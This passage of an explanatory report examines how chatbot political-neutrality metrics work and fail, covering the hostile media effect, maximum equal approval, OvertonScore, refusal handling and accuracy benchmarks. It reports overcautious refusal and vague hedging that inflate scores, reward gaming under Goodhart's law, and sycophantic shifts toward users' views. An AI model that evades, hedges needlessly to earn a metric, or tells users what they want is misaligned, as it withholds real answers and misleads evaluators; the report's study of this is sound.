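|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References favourable to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References unfavourable to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers expected to become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought that the coverage favoured the other. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Vallone, Ross and Lepper proposed two explanations. One is that partisans believe most of the reliable evidence supports their side, so a report that gives both sides equal weight looks unfair to them. The other is that the two sides notice or remember different content, as their estimates of favourable and unfavourable references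 suggest. Partisans who considered themselves better informed saw more bias.

The neutral students' ratings were closer to the pro-Israeli group's, so the coverage may have leaned somewhat against Israel. The experiment shows that partisans can disagree sharply about identical material, but not that the material was balanced.

The hostile media effect could produce a false slant score. Suppose people rate an answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right), and the effect shifts each party's ratings three points toward the other side. A balanced answer will get −3 from Republicans and +3 from Democrats, which averages zero if the two groups are the same size. If Republicans' ratings shift by five points instead, the average becomes −1, and the tester reports a left slant that doesn't exist.

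Cross-party agreement is a good reply to this objection. The hostile media effect should make Democrats see a slant to the right, yet in the 2025 study they too thought that most companies' models leaned left. In the example with three-point shifts, an answer with a true slant of −5 would get −8 from Republicans and −2 from Democrats. Both groups would see a left slant and Republicans would see a larger one, as in the 2025 study. The effect can therefore distort the perceived size of a slant, but it doesn't easily explain why Democrats see a slant towards their own party.

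Agreement between raters from both parties is weaker evidence that an answer is unfair than that it favours one side. Both groups may recognise that a statement favours the Democrats because Democrats usually make it, and they could do so just as well if the statement were accurate.

The effect also depends on strong feelings. Vallone and colleagues did not find it in earlier pilot studies about the 1980 presidential election, because few participants in those studies felt strongly about either candidate. People who read chatbot answers in a survey may be similarly detached and judge the answers more mildly than an activist who asked the question in earnest.

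### The answer that both sides approve of

The standard of maximum equal approval makes the disagreement between partisans part of the definition of neutrality. Let s₁ and s₂ be the average approval that the two sides of an issue give an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues first discard every answer that another one beats, meaning that the other scores higher with one side and at least as high with the other side. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. The most neutral answer, y*, is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval differs least:

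y* = argmin |s₁ − s₂|, over all answers y on the frontier

Here is how the rule would choose between four answers about a carbon tax, with invented scores.

| Answer | Supporters of the tax | Opponents | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| A argues for the tax | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | Yes |
| B gives the best case for each side | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 | Yes |
| C says only that the issue is complex | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | No, because B beats it |
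| D argues against the tax | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.34 | Yes |

Both sides approve of answer C equally, but it is excluded because both prefer B. Of the three remaining answers, B has the smallest difference in approval between the sides, so it wins.

The choice of formula can matter in close cases. A fifth answer with scores of 0.63 and 0.65 would beat B under this rule, since its scores differ by only 0.02. A rule that chose the answer with the highest minimum score would still pick B, whose lower score is 0.64. Stray and colleagues tried both rules and a third based on ratios, and found that the choice made little difference to their results.

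The study covered 20 issues, with ten questions on each. Almost all the questions came from Reddit posts, and they ranged from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer that condensed those two into paragraphs of equal length. Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1).

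| Type of answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

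The balanced answers won on 12 of the 20 issues. Their average approval was about the same on both sides, a little below the 0.75 that stands for "agree". On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

Grok's default answers also got nearly equal approval from liberals and conservatives, but both groups liked them less than the balanced answers, and Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue. A measure of slant alone would rate Grok's answers and the balanced ones as about equally neutral. Grok's near-equal approval is also an average across issues. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy.

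Partisans' approval was only about 8% lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side, falling from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion (26% among conservatives) and moving police funding to social services (14% among liberals). Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all, since each side got a paragraph of the same length. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

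The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Participants read 29,736 answers, or about 186 for each type of answer on each issue. If the two sides were equal in number and individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the sides would have a margin of error of about 0.09. A few of the 20 winners could therefore have won by chance. The near-equality of the balanced answers over all 20 issues is much more certain. The sample was also younger and more female than the American public, and the method has not yet been shown to work in other countries.

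In the original proposal, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) wanted to ask readers whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, and distinguished this from asking whether it is the text they want. The main results of the 2026 study instead use readers' plain approval of the answer, which is closer to the second question. An opponent of abortion might accept that a balanced answer represents their side fairly and still disapprove of it.

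Stray also expected the hostile media effect to limit approval on the most divisive questions, and suggested that the best answer on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might satisfy only 20% of each side. None of the study's 20 issues was about a foreign war, so the scores above 0.60 aren't evidence that this guess was too pessimistic.

### How many views an answer represents

Maximum equal approval, as tested, divides people into two sides. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, looked for finer divisions and asked how many of the resulting views an answer represents. Their measure, OvertonScore, turns the idea of showing many reasonable views at once into a number. For one question, coverage is:

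coverage = number of views the answer represents / number of distinct views

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all questions. A second version weights each view by the share of people who hold it.

One of the questions was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The researchers found six views. OpenAI's o4-mini represented two of them: a call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which about 5% supported. Its coverage was 2/6, or 0.33, and its weighted coverage was 0.61 + 0.05, or about 0.66. The other seven models represented none of the six views and scored zero.

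To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each three of 60 questions. The participants wrote their own opinion, voted on at least ten statements by others, and rated how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 to 5. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. The researchers counted a view as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4. As a check on the groups, they compared approval rates. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from outside it. Some of that difference is inevitable, because the same votes determined the groups.

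The models' OvertonScores averaged about 0.35 to 0.41, so a typical answer represented fewer than half of the views. The best answers of all eight models together covered only 69% of the views. The weighted scores averaged 0.48. A hypothetical model that always represented only the largest group would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight models.

These figures depend on how a view is defined. About 60 people answered each question, and the algorithm could treat a single person as a group. On whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet represented four of eight views, but those four groups contained only about 7% of the participants, probably one person each. The unweighted score counts one such person as much as a group of 40, so the weighted score is a useful check on it.

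Most of the 60 questions are also not about party politics. Only 15 come from the slant study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and the other 45 concern values and everyday life, including "Are 'soulmates' real?" On the 15 political questions, the average OvertonScore was only about 0.28. DeepSeek V3 came first overall but last on the political questions, while o4-mini came first on the political questions and second from last on the others. The overall ranking could therefore mislead someone choosing a chatbot for political questions.

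### Whether neutral models leave out more views

The three studies put different questions to their participants, and they also treat disagreement differently.

| Measure | Question for the reader | Whose opinions it compares | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slant score | Which party does the answer favour? | Democrats, Republicans and independents | Zero |
| Maximum equal approval | Do you approve of the answer? | Two sides of each issue | High and equal approval |
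| OvertonScore | Does the answer represent your view? | Every group that votes alike | Every group feels represented |

Only Llama 4 Maverick appears in all three studies, so their results can't show whether the three measures rank models alike. Poole-Dayan and colleagues could compare two of the measures because the slant study had also tested seven of their models. On the 15 shared questions, models with less slant tended to represent fewer views (r = −0.41). The researchers conclude that neutrality and pluralism are distinct constructs and suggest there may be a trade-off between them. A generic answer that leaves out minority views could seem neutral, while one that mentions more views might seem slanted.

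Seven models are too few to settle whether there is a trade-off. With that sample, an observed correlation of −0.41 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.89 to +0.50. The reported rank correlation implies that 13 of the 21 pairs of models fit a trade-off and eight contradict it. The 15 questions also measure each model's coverage imprecisely, and only two of the eight models differed significantly from the average on them.

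The scoring rule could produce a negative correlation even without a real trade-off. Suppose six groups each give an answer an average of 3.8 out of 5. All of them feel fairly well represented, but no group's average reaches the threshold of 4, so the answer's OvertonScore is zero. Another answer gets 4.5 from two groups and 1 from the other four, and scores 0.33. The first answer would probably seem more neutral despite its lower score.

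The results for o4-mini fit this explanation. On gun control, it represented supporters of stricter laws and the small mixed group, but none of the other four views. On climate policy, it represented one of four views, support for regulation, which about 80% of participants held. Participants in the slant study rated o4-mini the second most slanted model, and on these two issues its high coverage came partly from answers that satisfied a large left-leaning group. However, the rankings were similar with thresholds between 3.6 and 4, which is some evidence against the explanation. A score that gave credit for partial representation would test it better.

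An automated version of the benchmark placed Gemini 3 Pro last of 11 models. People had rated earlier Gemini models the most neutral, so this result would fit a trade-off, but it is weak evidence for one because the automated scores predict the human ranking poorly. Across the original eight models, the published automated and human scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.26. The paper's figure of 0.88 comes from a test that replaced the human ratings of only one of the eight models at a time.

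The evidence therefore doesn't establish that neutral models leave out more views. But o4-mini ranked very differently on the two measures, so a buyer has reason to check inclusiveness separately.

### One quality or a general impression

Stray and colleagues found a much closer link between the qualities. Their participants rated how much they approved of each answer and whether it was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. Once the researchers reversed the bias scale, all these ratings correlated positively, most of them strongly.

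This is compatible with the negative correlation in the other study. The correlation here is across individual readers, who tend to call an answer unbiased if it includes their own view. The other study's correlation is across models, whose scores combine the opinions of readers who disagree. An answer that pleases 80% of readers and annoys the rest will produce a positive correlation between inclusion and lack of bias among individuals, but can still look slanted overall.

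Stray and colleagues interpret the strong correlations as evidence of a stable construct they call ideologically motivated approval. They cite newspaper research in which readers' ratings of accuracy, fairness and completeness all reflected a single factor. Their main findings changed little when they replaced approval with any of the other statements, which is good evidence that the wording of the question did not produce the result.

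However, positive correlations don't show that all the ratings measure one quality, since different qualities, such as height and weight, can also be correlated. In this study, the same person gave all the ratings of an answer, on the same screen and the same five-point scale. A reader who liked the answer may have agreed with every favourable statement about it, a halo effect like the one among the schoolchildren in 1934.

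The study's comparison of one-sided and balanced answers gives some evidence that readers' fairness ratings seem to depend heavily on whether an answer takes their side. Readers rated balanced answers slightly less fair than answers that argued only for their own side, by no more than 2% on average. If they had judged fairness separately from agreement, they should have rated the balanced answers fairer. They did make some distinction between the two, because approval fell further than fairness ratings did when answers were balanced.

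Readers also seemed to notice balance when they described answers in their own words. Of the comments on balanced answers that people liked, 66% praised the presentation of both sides, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. A language model classified the comments. People may therefore recognise balance without basing their fairness ratings mainly on it.

A halo effect is less of a problem for maximum equal approval than for a simple average of fairness ratings, because maximum equal approval compares the reactions of people who want different things and doesn't require any reader to recognise neutrality. If supporters and opponents of a carbon tax both approve of an answer, the answer is acceptable to both, whatever their reasons. But the same data don't justify separate scores for fairness, bias and inclusiveness, and they can't establish accuracy, because none of the seven statements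 mentioned it.

A researcher could test whether people can separate these qualities by asking a different group of raters to judge each one. The answers should be ones in which the qualities conflict, such as the inclusive but misleading answer about carbon taxes and the accurate but one-sided one. Raters judging inclusiveness should prefer the misleading answer, and raters judging accuracy should prefer the one-sided answer. If both groups prefer whichever answer suits their politics, both sets of ratings measure political agreement instead of the assigned quality.

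## How hedging, refusal and evasion affect the scores

A developer can improve a neutrality score by teaching its chatbot to explain both sides better or by making it more cautious, and caution is usually easier to teach.

### Goodhart's law

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, applies this to the way developers train chatbots. People rank a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers that would rank highly. At first the rankings and the answers improve together. Past some point, training rewards pleasing the raters more than being right, so the model's ratings rise while its answers get worse.

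A political score can become less valid once a model is trained to raise it. Without such training, the number of counterarguments in an answer is a reasonable sign of balance, because a writer who mentions the other side has usually given it some thought. But a model trained to increase that number can do so by adding the same stock caveat to every answer.

In *Assessing Political Prudence of Open-domain Chatbots* (2021), Bang, Lee and colleagues wrote that the usual method at the time was to detect a political topic and change the subject, which they considered safe but evasive. They built a chatbot that instead replied to political remarks with text from Wikipedia, and it scored best of the six they tested on partisanship, offensiveness and slant. But the slant test penalised only replies that agreed or disagreed with a user's biased remark, so a reply that ignored the remark passed. When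 a tester mentioned news that Alaska's voters would vote for Trump, the chatbot gave the date of the 2016 election. Bang and colleagues acknowledged that the retrieved text was not always relevant enough.

### Which metrics reward which behaviour

The table shows how five behaviours would affect the main metrics if a chatbot treated both sides alike. "Rewards" means the behaviour improves the published result. The entries follow from the scoring rules, and those marked "probably" are less certain.

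| Metric | Refusing | Saying only that the issue is complex | Adding caveats to everything | Arguing equally well for either side on request | Giving both sides with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, missing answers at the midpoint | Rewards | Rewards | Little effect | Not tested | Rewards |
| Anthropic's even-handedness | Probably rewards | Probably rewards | Rewards | Rewards | Rewards |
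| Anthropic's refusal rate | Penalises | Probably penalises | Little effect | Rewards | Rewards |
| Anthropic's opposing perspectives | Unclear | Probably rewards | Rewards | Penalises | Rewards |
| OpenAI's bias score | Penalises | Probably rewards | Probably rewards | Little effect | Rewards |
| Slant rated by people | Probably rewards | Probably rewards | Probably rewards | Not tested | Rewards |
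| Maximum equal approval | Penalises | Penalises | Depends on the caveats | Penalises | Rewards |
| OvertonScore | Penalises | Penalises | Depends on the caveats | Penalises | Rewards |

Every metric rewards an answer that presents both sides with evidence, but most also reward less informative answers. A questionnaire, for example, gives a well-informed account of both sides the same midpoint score as a refusal, because neither picks one of the fixed options.

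The grader in Anthropic's even-handedness test has no option for rating both answers as bad, so two equally vague replies can pass as similarly helpful. A pair may sometimes pass even if only one reply is vague, depending on which model is the grader. In Anthropic's appendix, GPT-5 passed some pairs that Claude failed in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagreed.

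The separate refusal rate counts open refusals but not heavy hedging, because Anthropic's grading instructions treat caveats, warnings and apologies as compatible with full compliance. A chatbot that adds caveats to everything can therefore score well on even-handedness and refusals, and also improve its score for opposing perspectives.

Vagueness isn't one of the five kinds of bias in OpenAI's test, and neither is a one-sided essay that the user asked for.

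Maximum equal approval and OvertonScore penalise empty answers most reliably, because they reward only answers that people approve of or feel represented by. But both metrics need many human raters, and both would penalise a good persuasive essay, because raters who disagree with it don't see the matching essay for their own side. The metrics therefore suit answers to open questions better than writing tasks.

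### How missing answers change the average

Suppose a questionnaire runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). A model answers 60 of the 100 items, with an average of −5, and refuses the other 40. If the tester counts each refusal as zero, the midpoint, the model's score is:

(60 × −5 + 40 × 0) / 100 = −3

When unanswered items count as zero, a model's score is the average of its actual answers multiplied by the share of items it answered. Leaving 40% of the items unanswered therefore shrinks a measured lean of any size by 40%. For example, a model whose answers average −5 would score −3, even though the answers it gave had not changed.

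Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 items and averages −5 on the other 60, on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right). A tester who leaves out the refusals reports −5, and one who scores them as 0 reports −3. If the model would have averaged +5 on the refused items, its average for all 100 would be −1, and both reported scores exaggerate its lean to the left. Without any information about the refused items, the tester can only calculate limits. The average would be −7 if all 40 answers were −10, and +1 if all were +10, so the results don't establish that the model leans left.

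Timoneda's experiment ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In each, the user revealed their politics in small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the answers to one question, whether abortion should be legal, from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers on abortion, while the other five systems each declined to in at least 76% of theirs. When Timoneda scored the answers that took no position at 5, those five systems looked balanced. But when DeepSeek did take a position, its average score was 0.1 for strongly conservative users and as much as 8.2 for other groups. Claude Opus 4.8's average also varied little between groups of users, although it took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and at most 5% of its answers to anyone else.

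The average can also hide a change between versions. With refusals scored at the midpoint, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. Among answers that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users, while Grok 4.3's averages with liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 4.3 had largely stopped agreeing with liberals but still agreed with conservatives.

Timoneda also calculated limits like those in the example. GPT-5.5 still tended to move towards the user's view even when Timoneda gave every missing answer the extreme score that would most weaken that tendency. Claude's tendency was based on only 65 answers, and the limits were consistent with a strong movement in either direction.

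However, Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it describes both sides in detail. The midpoint may represent a thorough account of the abortion debate fairly well, because such an account is close to a balanced answer, but a reply saying only that the model has no opinions contains nothing to place on the scale. Counting both as refusals may make Claude's 92% refusal rate on abortion look worse than it is.

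A chatbot that refuses to give a view may not have been neutral earlier in the conversation, and a tester who scores only the final question would miss this. DeepSeek declined about three-quarters of the direct questions on abortion, but it had already responded to users' statements of their own views. Its replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

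### Refusals depend on how the tester asks

The refusal rate changes with the test. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, testers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass and a Pew Research Center quiz, and told any chatbot that declined, up to five times, to choose one of the options. Most answered after one or two reminders, but Gemini kept refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused often, and sometimes chose an option while explaining that the choice was arbitrary. Counting such a choice as a political position would be a mistake.

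In Anthropic's test, the same Claude model refused only about 3% of requests. The two results are compatible, because a chatbot may decline to state its own opinion but still write an essay or explain a policy. Neither figure is the model's general refusal rate. Refusals of Swiss referendum questions varied with the length of the material, which also suggests that refusal rates depend on the test.

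*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared direct questions with conversations in which the user argued a case. Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of the direct conversations, but every model's refusal rate was 1% or less when users argued. Llama's rate on direct questions drops from 29.8% to 7.9% if a topic counts as refused only when the model declined to discuss it with all three simulated users.

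Refusals can also distort comparisons between politicians. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. The researchers left a model out of a comparison if it gave no usable answer, and they warned that the remaining models might be unusually willing to make confident forecasts.

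### Separating avoidance from lean

One way to avoid the midpoint problem is to estimate separately how often a model avoids a question and which way it leans when it answers. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) did this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that accounts for differences in question difficulty.

One study tested GPT-3.5 and a very small version of Llama 3.2, along with a liberal and a conservative version trained from each, on 105 statements about US politics. All six models answered every statement 105 times in their own words, and another language model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer". The unmodified GPT-3.5 avoided 92.55% of the statements and the unmodified Llama 55.02%. For the politically trained versions, the rates were between 0.42% and 12.56%.

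In the standard form of the first-stage model, the probability that a language model avoids statement i is:

P(avoid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's general tendency to avoid, b is the level of θ at which it would avoid this statement half the time, and a is how sharply the statement separates models that tend to avoid from those that tend to answer. If a is 1.5, the model avoids the statement about 82% of the time when θ is one unit above b and about 18% of the time when θ is one unit below. A second stage then estimates the political lean using only the answers the model did give.

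Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary chatbots are less ideologically biased than earlier studies suggested. The avoidance rates show that forced-choice tests can badly misrepresent how GPT-3.5 usually responded. They are weaker evidence about its political lean, because the second stage has only about eight answers from each run of 105 statements. Both unmodified models scored between their liberal and conservative versions, but that range is wide. Wachter and colleagues also count avoidance as good "alignment" in the first stage, which assumes that a chatbot should avoid these statements. They describe the work as a pilot study, and both models are old or very small by current standards.

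Refusals can make a model look either more or less even-handed. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 5,600 pairs of prompts about imaginary violations of international law. In one pair, one prompt describes Russian forces bombing an apartment building and killing Ukrainian civilians, and the other swaps the two sides. A language model scored the differences between the two answers from 0 (none) to 15.

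For countries in conflict or tension, Qwen3.5-122B had the worst score of the seven models, 4.96. Leaving out every pair with a refusal reduced the score to 3.56. Leaving out the pairs in which the model rejected the premise, for instance by saying the events had not happened, reduced it to 3.27. Much of the unevenness came from which scenarios the model would analyse. In 18% of pairs, it fully refused one version but not the other.

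GPT-OSS-120B had the best score, 2.87. It refused 21.1% of the prompts, but usually refused both versions, and two matching refusals don't count as a difference. Abboud and colleagues say that the low score partly reflects these refusals. The effect was small, though. Without them the score rises only to 2.98, almost the same as the 2.97 for Gemma, which hardly ever refused. (Such comparisons between models are rough, because each model's refusals remove different pairs.)

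### Deliberate tuning and side effects

Nobody appears to have shown that an AI company trained a chatbot on a political bias test to raise its score. The Brookings researchers wondered whether the companies' own tests could be gamed, but gave no example. Companies do train their models towards the qualities they measure. Anthropic, for instance, says it trains Claude to treat viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", which is close to what its test rewards.

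Some refusals result from deliberate training, though probably not training meant to affect scores. Anthropic, for example, has trained its models to discuss perspectives on controversial subjects such as abortion without expressing personal opinions, so it is natural for them to refuse a quiz that asks for opinions.

Grok is the clearest example of a developer changing a particular political answer. In July 2025 it told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the version released the next day named low birth rates instead. According to Brookings, Grok had also moved right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but the Pew quiz still placed it on the left as an "establishment liberal". A developer can therefore change one answer within a day, and a shift on one test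 may not appear on another, but neither finding shows that xAI was trying to change Grok's score on a test.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model to treat opposing subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, more alike. They report that rewarding balanced tone alone pushed the model towards hedging, refusing and presenting both sides without answering the question. Evasion was an easy way to earn that reward. They also report that rewarding helpfulness alone made the model accept whatever slant the prompt requested.

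Outside testers may not be able to tell whether a chatbot's refusals are a deliberate policy or a side effect of training. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more quiz questions than the previous version, and guessed that Anthropic had added safeguards, but training for another purpose could also have caused the change. The cause matters less than the result to a buyer who needs informative answers, but a developer has to know the cause to fix the problem.

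### When caution is justified

Hedging can make an answer more accurate. Most studies find that carbon prices cut emissions, but by varying amounts, so a chatbot that predicted a precise reduction for a particular country would be overconfident. The US executive order requires models to acknowledge uncertainty. But other tests reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty, and Timoneda cites research that attributes some false answers to such tests.

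A chatbot may be right to decline to take sides, especially if it talks to hundreds of millions of people. Vetto, a company with a benchmark for Brazil's 2026 election, counts refusal as correct when a user presses the chatbot to endorse a side. It also checks whether the refusal partly endorses a side through its tone or hedging, and whether the chatbot gives a principled reason instead of just calling the subject sensitive.

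The refusals in Timoneda's experiment partly support this defence. The systems declined to take positions on abortion far more often than on settled questions. None refused to condemn Nazism, and all except Gemma almost always took a position on climate change. We would expect these results from a chatbot that declines to take positions only in disputes about values.

Restraint should not depend on who is asking. Claude's greater willingness to give conservatives a position on abortion is hard to justify on principle. So is Gemma's treatment of climate sceptics, who got a position only about half the time, while other users got one at least 96% of the time. Restraint also doesn't require withholding information. A chatbot that declines to say whether abortion should be legal can still explain the law, the medical facts and the main moral arguments.

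Unequal caution isn't always political favouritism. Abboud and colleagues point out that a model may reject one version of a scenario because it conflicts with the model's information about the two countries. The correction may be accurate, but only users who ask about the other version get a full analysis. When the researchers told the models to accept the stated facts, both Qwen models became less uneven. A critic who saw only the original scores might have attributed all of the unevenness to a preference for one country.

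### Reporting refusals separately

The simplest remedy is to publish the refusal rate next to the lean of the actual answers, for each side and each type of user. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with leaving refusals out, though it studied nationality rather than party politics. Its prompts were about American and North Korean people with various mental health conditions. In one set, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans.

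Many bias studies discard refusals before scoring, which hides differences in how often a model refuses each group. Including the refusals made the gap between the nationalities look smaller, because two of the four language models used as graders could tell biased answers from unbiased ones but mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. A grader that reads one answer at a time can't detect that a model refuses one group more often than another.

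Refusals can also be miscounted. In a second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues' first filter missed 20 refusals because it searched for "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the replies used a curly one. This error lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.76 to 1.15. The researchers also recommend a separate category for replies that begin with a disclaimer and then answer. Political tests would benefit from distinguishing open refusals, vague replies and informative answers that withhold an opinion, all of which Timoneda puts in a single category.

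### Comparing hedging across sides

A tester can score the hedging in each answer and subtract one side's score from the other's. Amayuelas and colleagues calculate this gap for hedging and refusals, and it is positive if the model was more cautious when arguing against a position than for it. For example, if an essay for gun control scores 2 out of 5 for hedging and an essay against it scores 4, the gap is 2. The average score of 3 would not show this imbalance.

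In an example from Phan and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique with ten headings when asked to attack Christianity. When asked to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack", offered a narrower critique and took care to distinguish Muslims from extremists. Either answer might seem defensible by itself, but together they show that the model applied its caution unevenly.

A chatbot that scores 5 for hedging on both sides has a gap of zero, even if its answers are useless. Opposite gaps on different issues can also cancel out when averaged, so the tester should report the average size of the gap as well as its direction. Where the evidence is much stronger on one side, equal hedging would be false balance.

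### Scoring substance

A tester can require both balance and substance so that a model doesn't earn points with empty answers. Phan and colleagues did this in training by multiplying a reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. Suppose each reward runs from 0 to 1. A vague answer gets 1.0 for balance and 0.1 for helpfulness, and a fuller answer with a slight lean gets 0.5 for each. Adding the rewards puts the vague answer ahead, 1.1 to 1.0, but multiplying them puts the fuller answer ahead, 0.25 to 0.10.

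The researchers trained a small Qwen model with this reward and also rewarded it for helpfulness on a separate set of prompts. Its score for balanced framing rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores were higher than those of every leading model they tested. This is good evidence that a developer can make a model's answers more balanced without making them less helpful.

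Because language models graded the answers, the substance scores don't show that the answers were accurate or that voters would find them fair. Developers can also optimize chatbots for a substance score. If the grader favors detail, it may reward long answers or impressive but irrelevant statistics, so the grading instructions should ask whether the answer contains the facts and arguments that the user needs.

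### Using unseen prompts

Testing with new prompts that are kept secret can reveal whether a model was tuned to published ones. Similarly, changing the grader can reveal whether a model was tuned to the one used in training. Phan and colleagues trained their model with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader but scored the results with GPT-5.5, and they report that the improvement carried over to other tests. If the gains had disappeared with the new grader, the model would probably have been tuned to Gemini's grading.

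A secret set of test prompts becomes less useful over time if a developer receives a score after every attempt and keeps the best-scoring version, because this gradually tunes the model to prompts the developer has never seen. The tester therefore needs to replace some of them regularly. Secret prompts also don't reveal a general habit of evasion. A chatbot that has learned to call every political issue complex will do so on new issues too, and if the scoring rule rewards that reply, it will score as high on the secret prompts as on the published ones.

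## Evidence on accuracy and on what users learn

A chatbot that favours neither party can still get facts wrong or leave them out. Very few researchers have scored the same answers for both bias and how well informed they are, which is necessary to learn whether less biased answers are also better informed. The two clearest examples, both published in 2026, score neutrality and accuracy separately but do not report how closely the scores correlate. Buyers therefore have little basis for treating a good bias score as a sign of accurate answers.

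### Accuracy and neutrality in the same answers

Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots with the help of expert panels, put 3,136 prompts about news and current affairs to four chatbots in the months before May 2026. Language models calibrated to the experts' judgments then graded 12,542 answers for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives these results:

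| Chatbot | Answers with at least one factual error | Direction of neutrality failures |
|---|---:|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | Left about 16 times as often as right |
| Gemini | 25% | Left 5 times as often as right |
| Claude | 41% | Left 13 times as often as right |
| Grok | 43% | Right 4 times as often as left |

ChatGPT was by far the most accurate, yet its neutrality failures were the most one-sided. Claude's were nearly as one-sided, and its answers contained errors more than four times as often. Four chatbots are too few for a correlation, but the direction of a chatbot's lean was clearly a poor guide to its accuracy. (The last column doesn't show how often each chatbot failed. Across all four, almost a quarter of answers did.)

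A bias test could mislead a buyer. For example, Forum AI gave the chatbots the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT endorsed whichever statement it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Only Claude and Gemini passed. A tester who used only pairs like this would have ranked Claude above ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT was much more accurate.

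Forum AI has not published the share of answers that are both slanted and wrong, which would be the most useful figure. Overall, 30% of answers contained an error and just under a quarter failed on neutrality, so if the two faults were unrelated, about 7% of answers would have both. A much higher share would suggest that slanted answers are more likely to be wrong.

The error rates also depend on how much a chatbot says. If 2% of a chatbot's factual claims are wrong and its errors are independent, an answer with five claims will contain at least one error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 25 claims about 40% of the time. Some of the gap between ChatGPT and Claude could therefore come from one of them giving longer or more detailed answers. Comparing errors per claim would be fairer, and a chatbot couldn't improve that figure just by saying less.

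*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI checked its graders. Two experts judged neutrality independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The automated grader matched the experts' final verdicts well. The experts' agreement on the direction of a lean was 0.65, just below the minimum of 0.67 that the company had set. The accuracy grader is at an earlier stage of validation, so the error rates in the table are the least certain part of the results.

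The neutrality grader also fails answers that leave a false premise uncorrected or treat strong and weak evidence as equal. This rule makes sense for a chatbot that should avoid false balance, but it means the neutrality score partly measures accuracy, so even a strong correlation between neutrality and accuracy would be hard to interpret.

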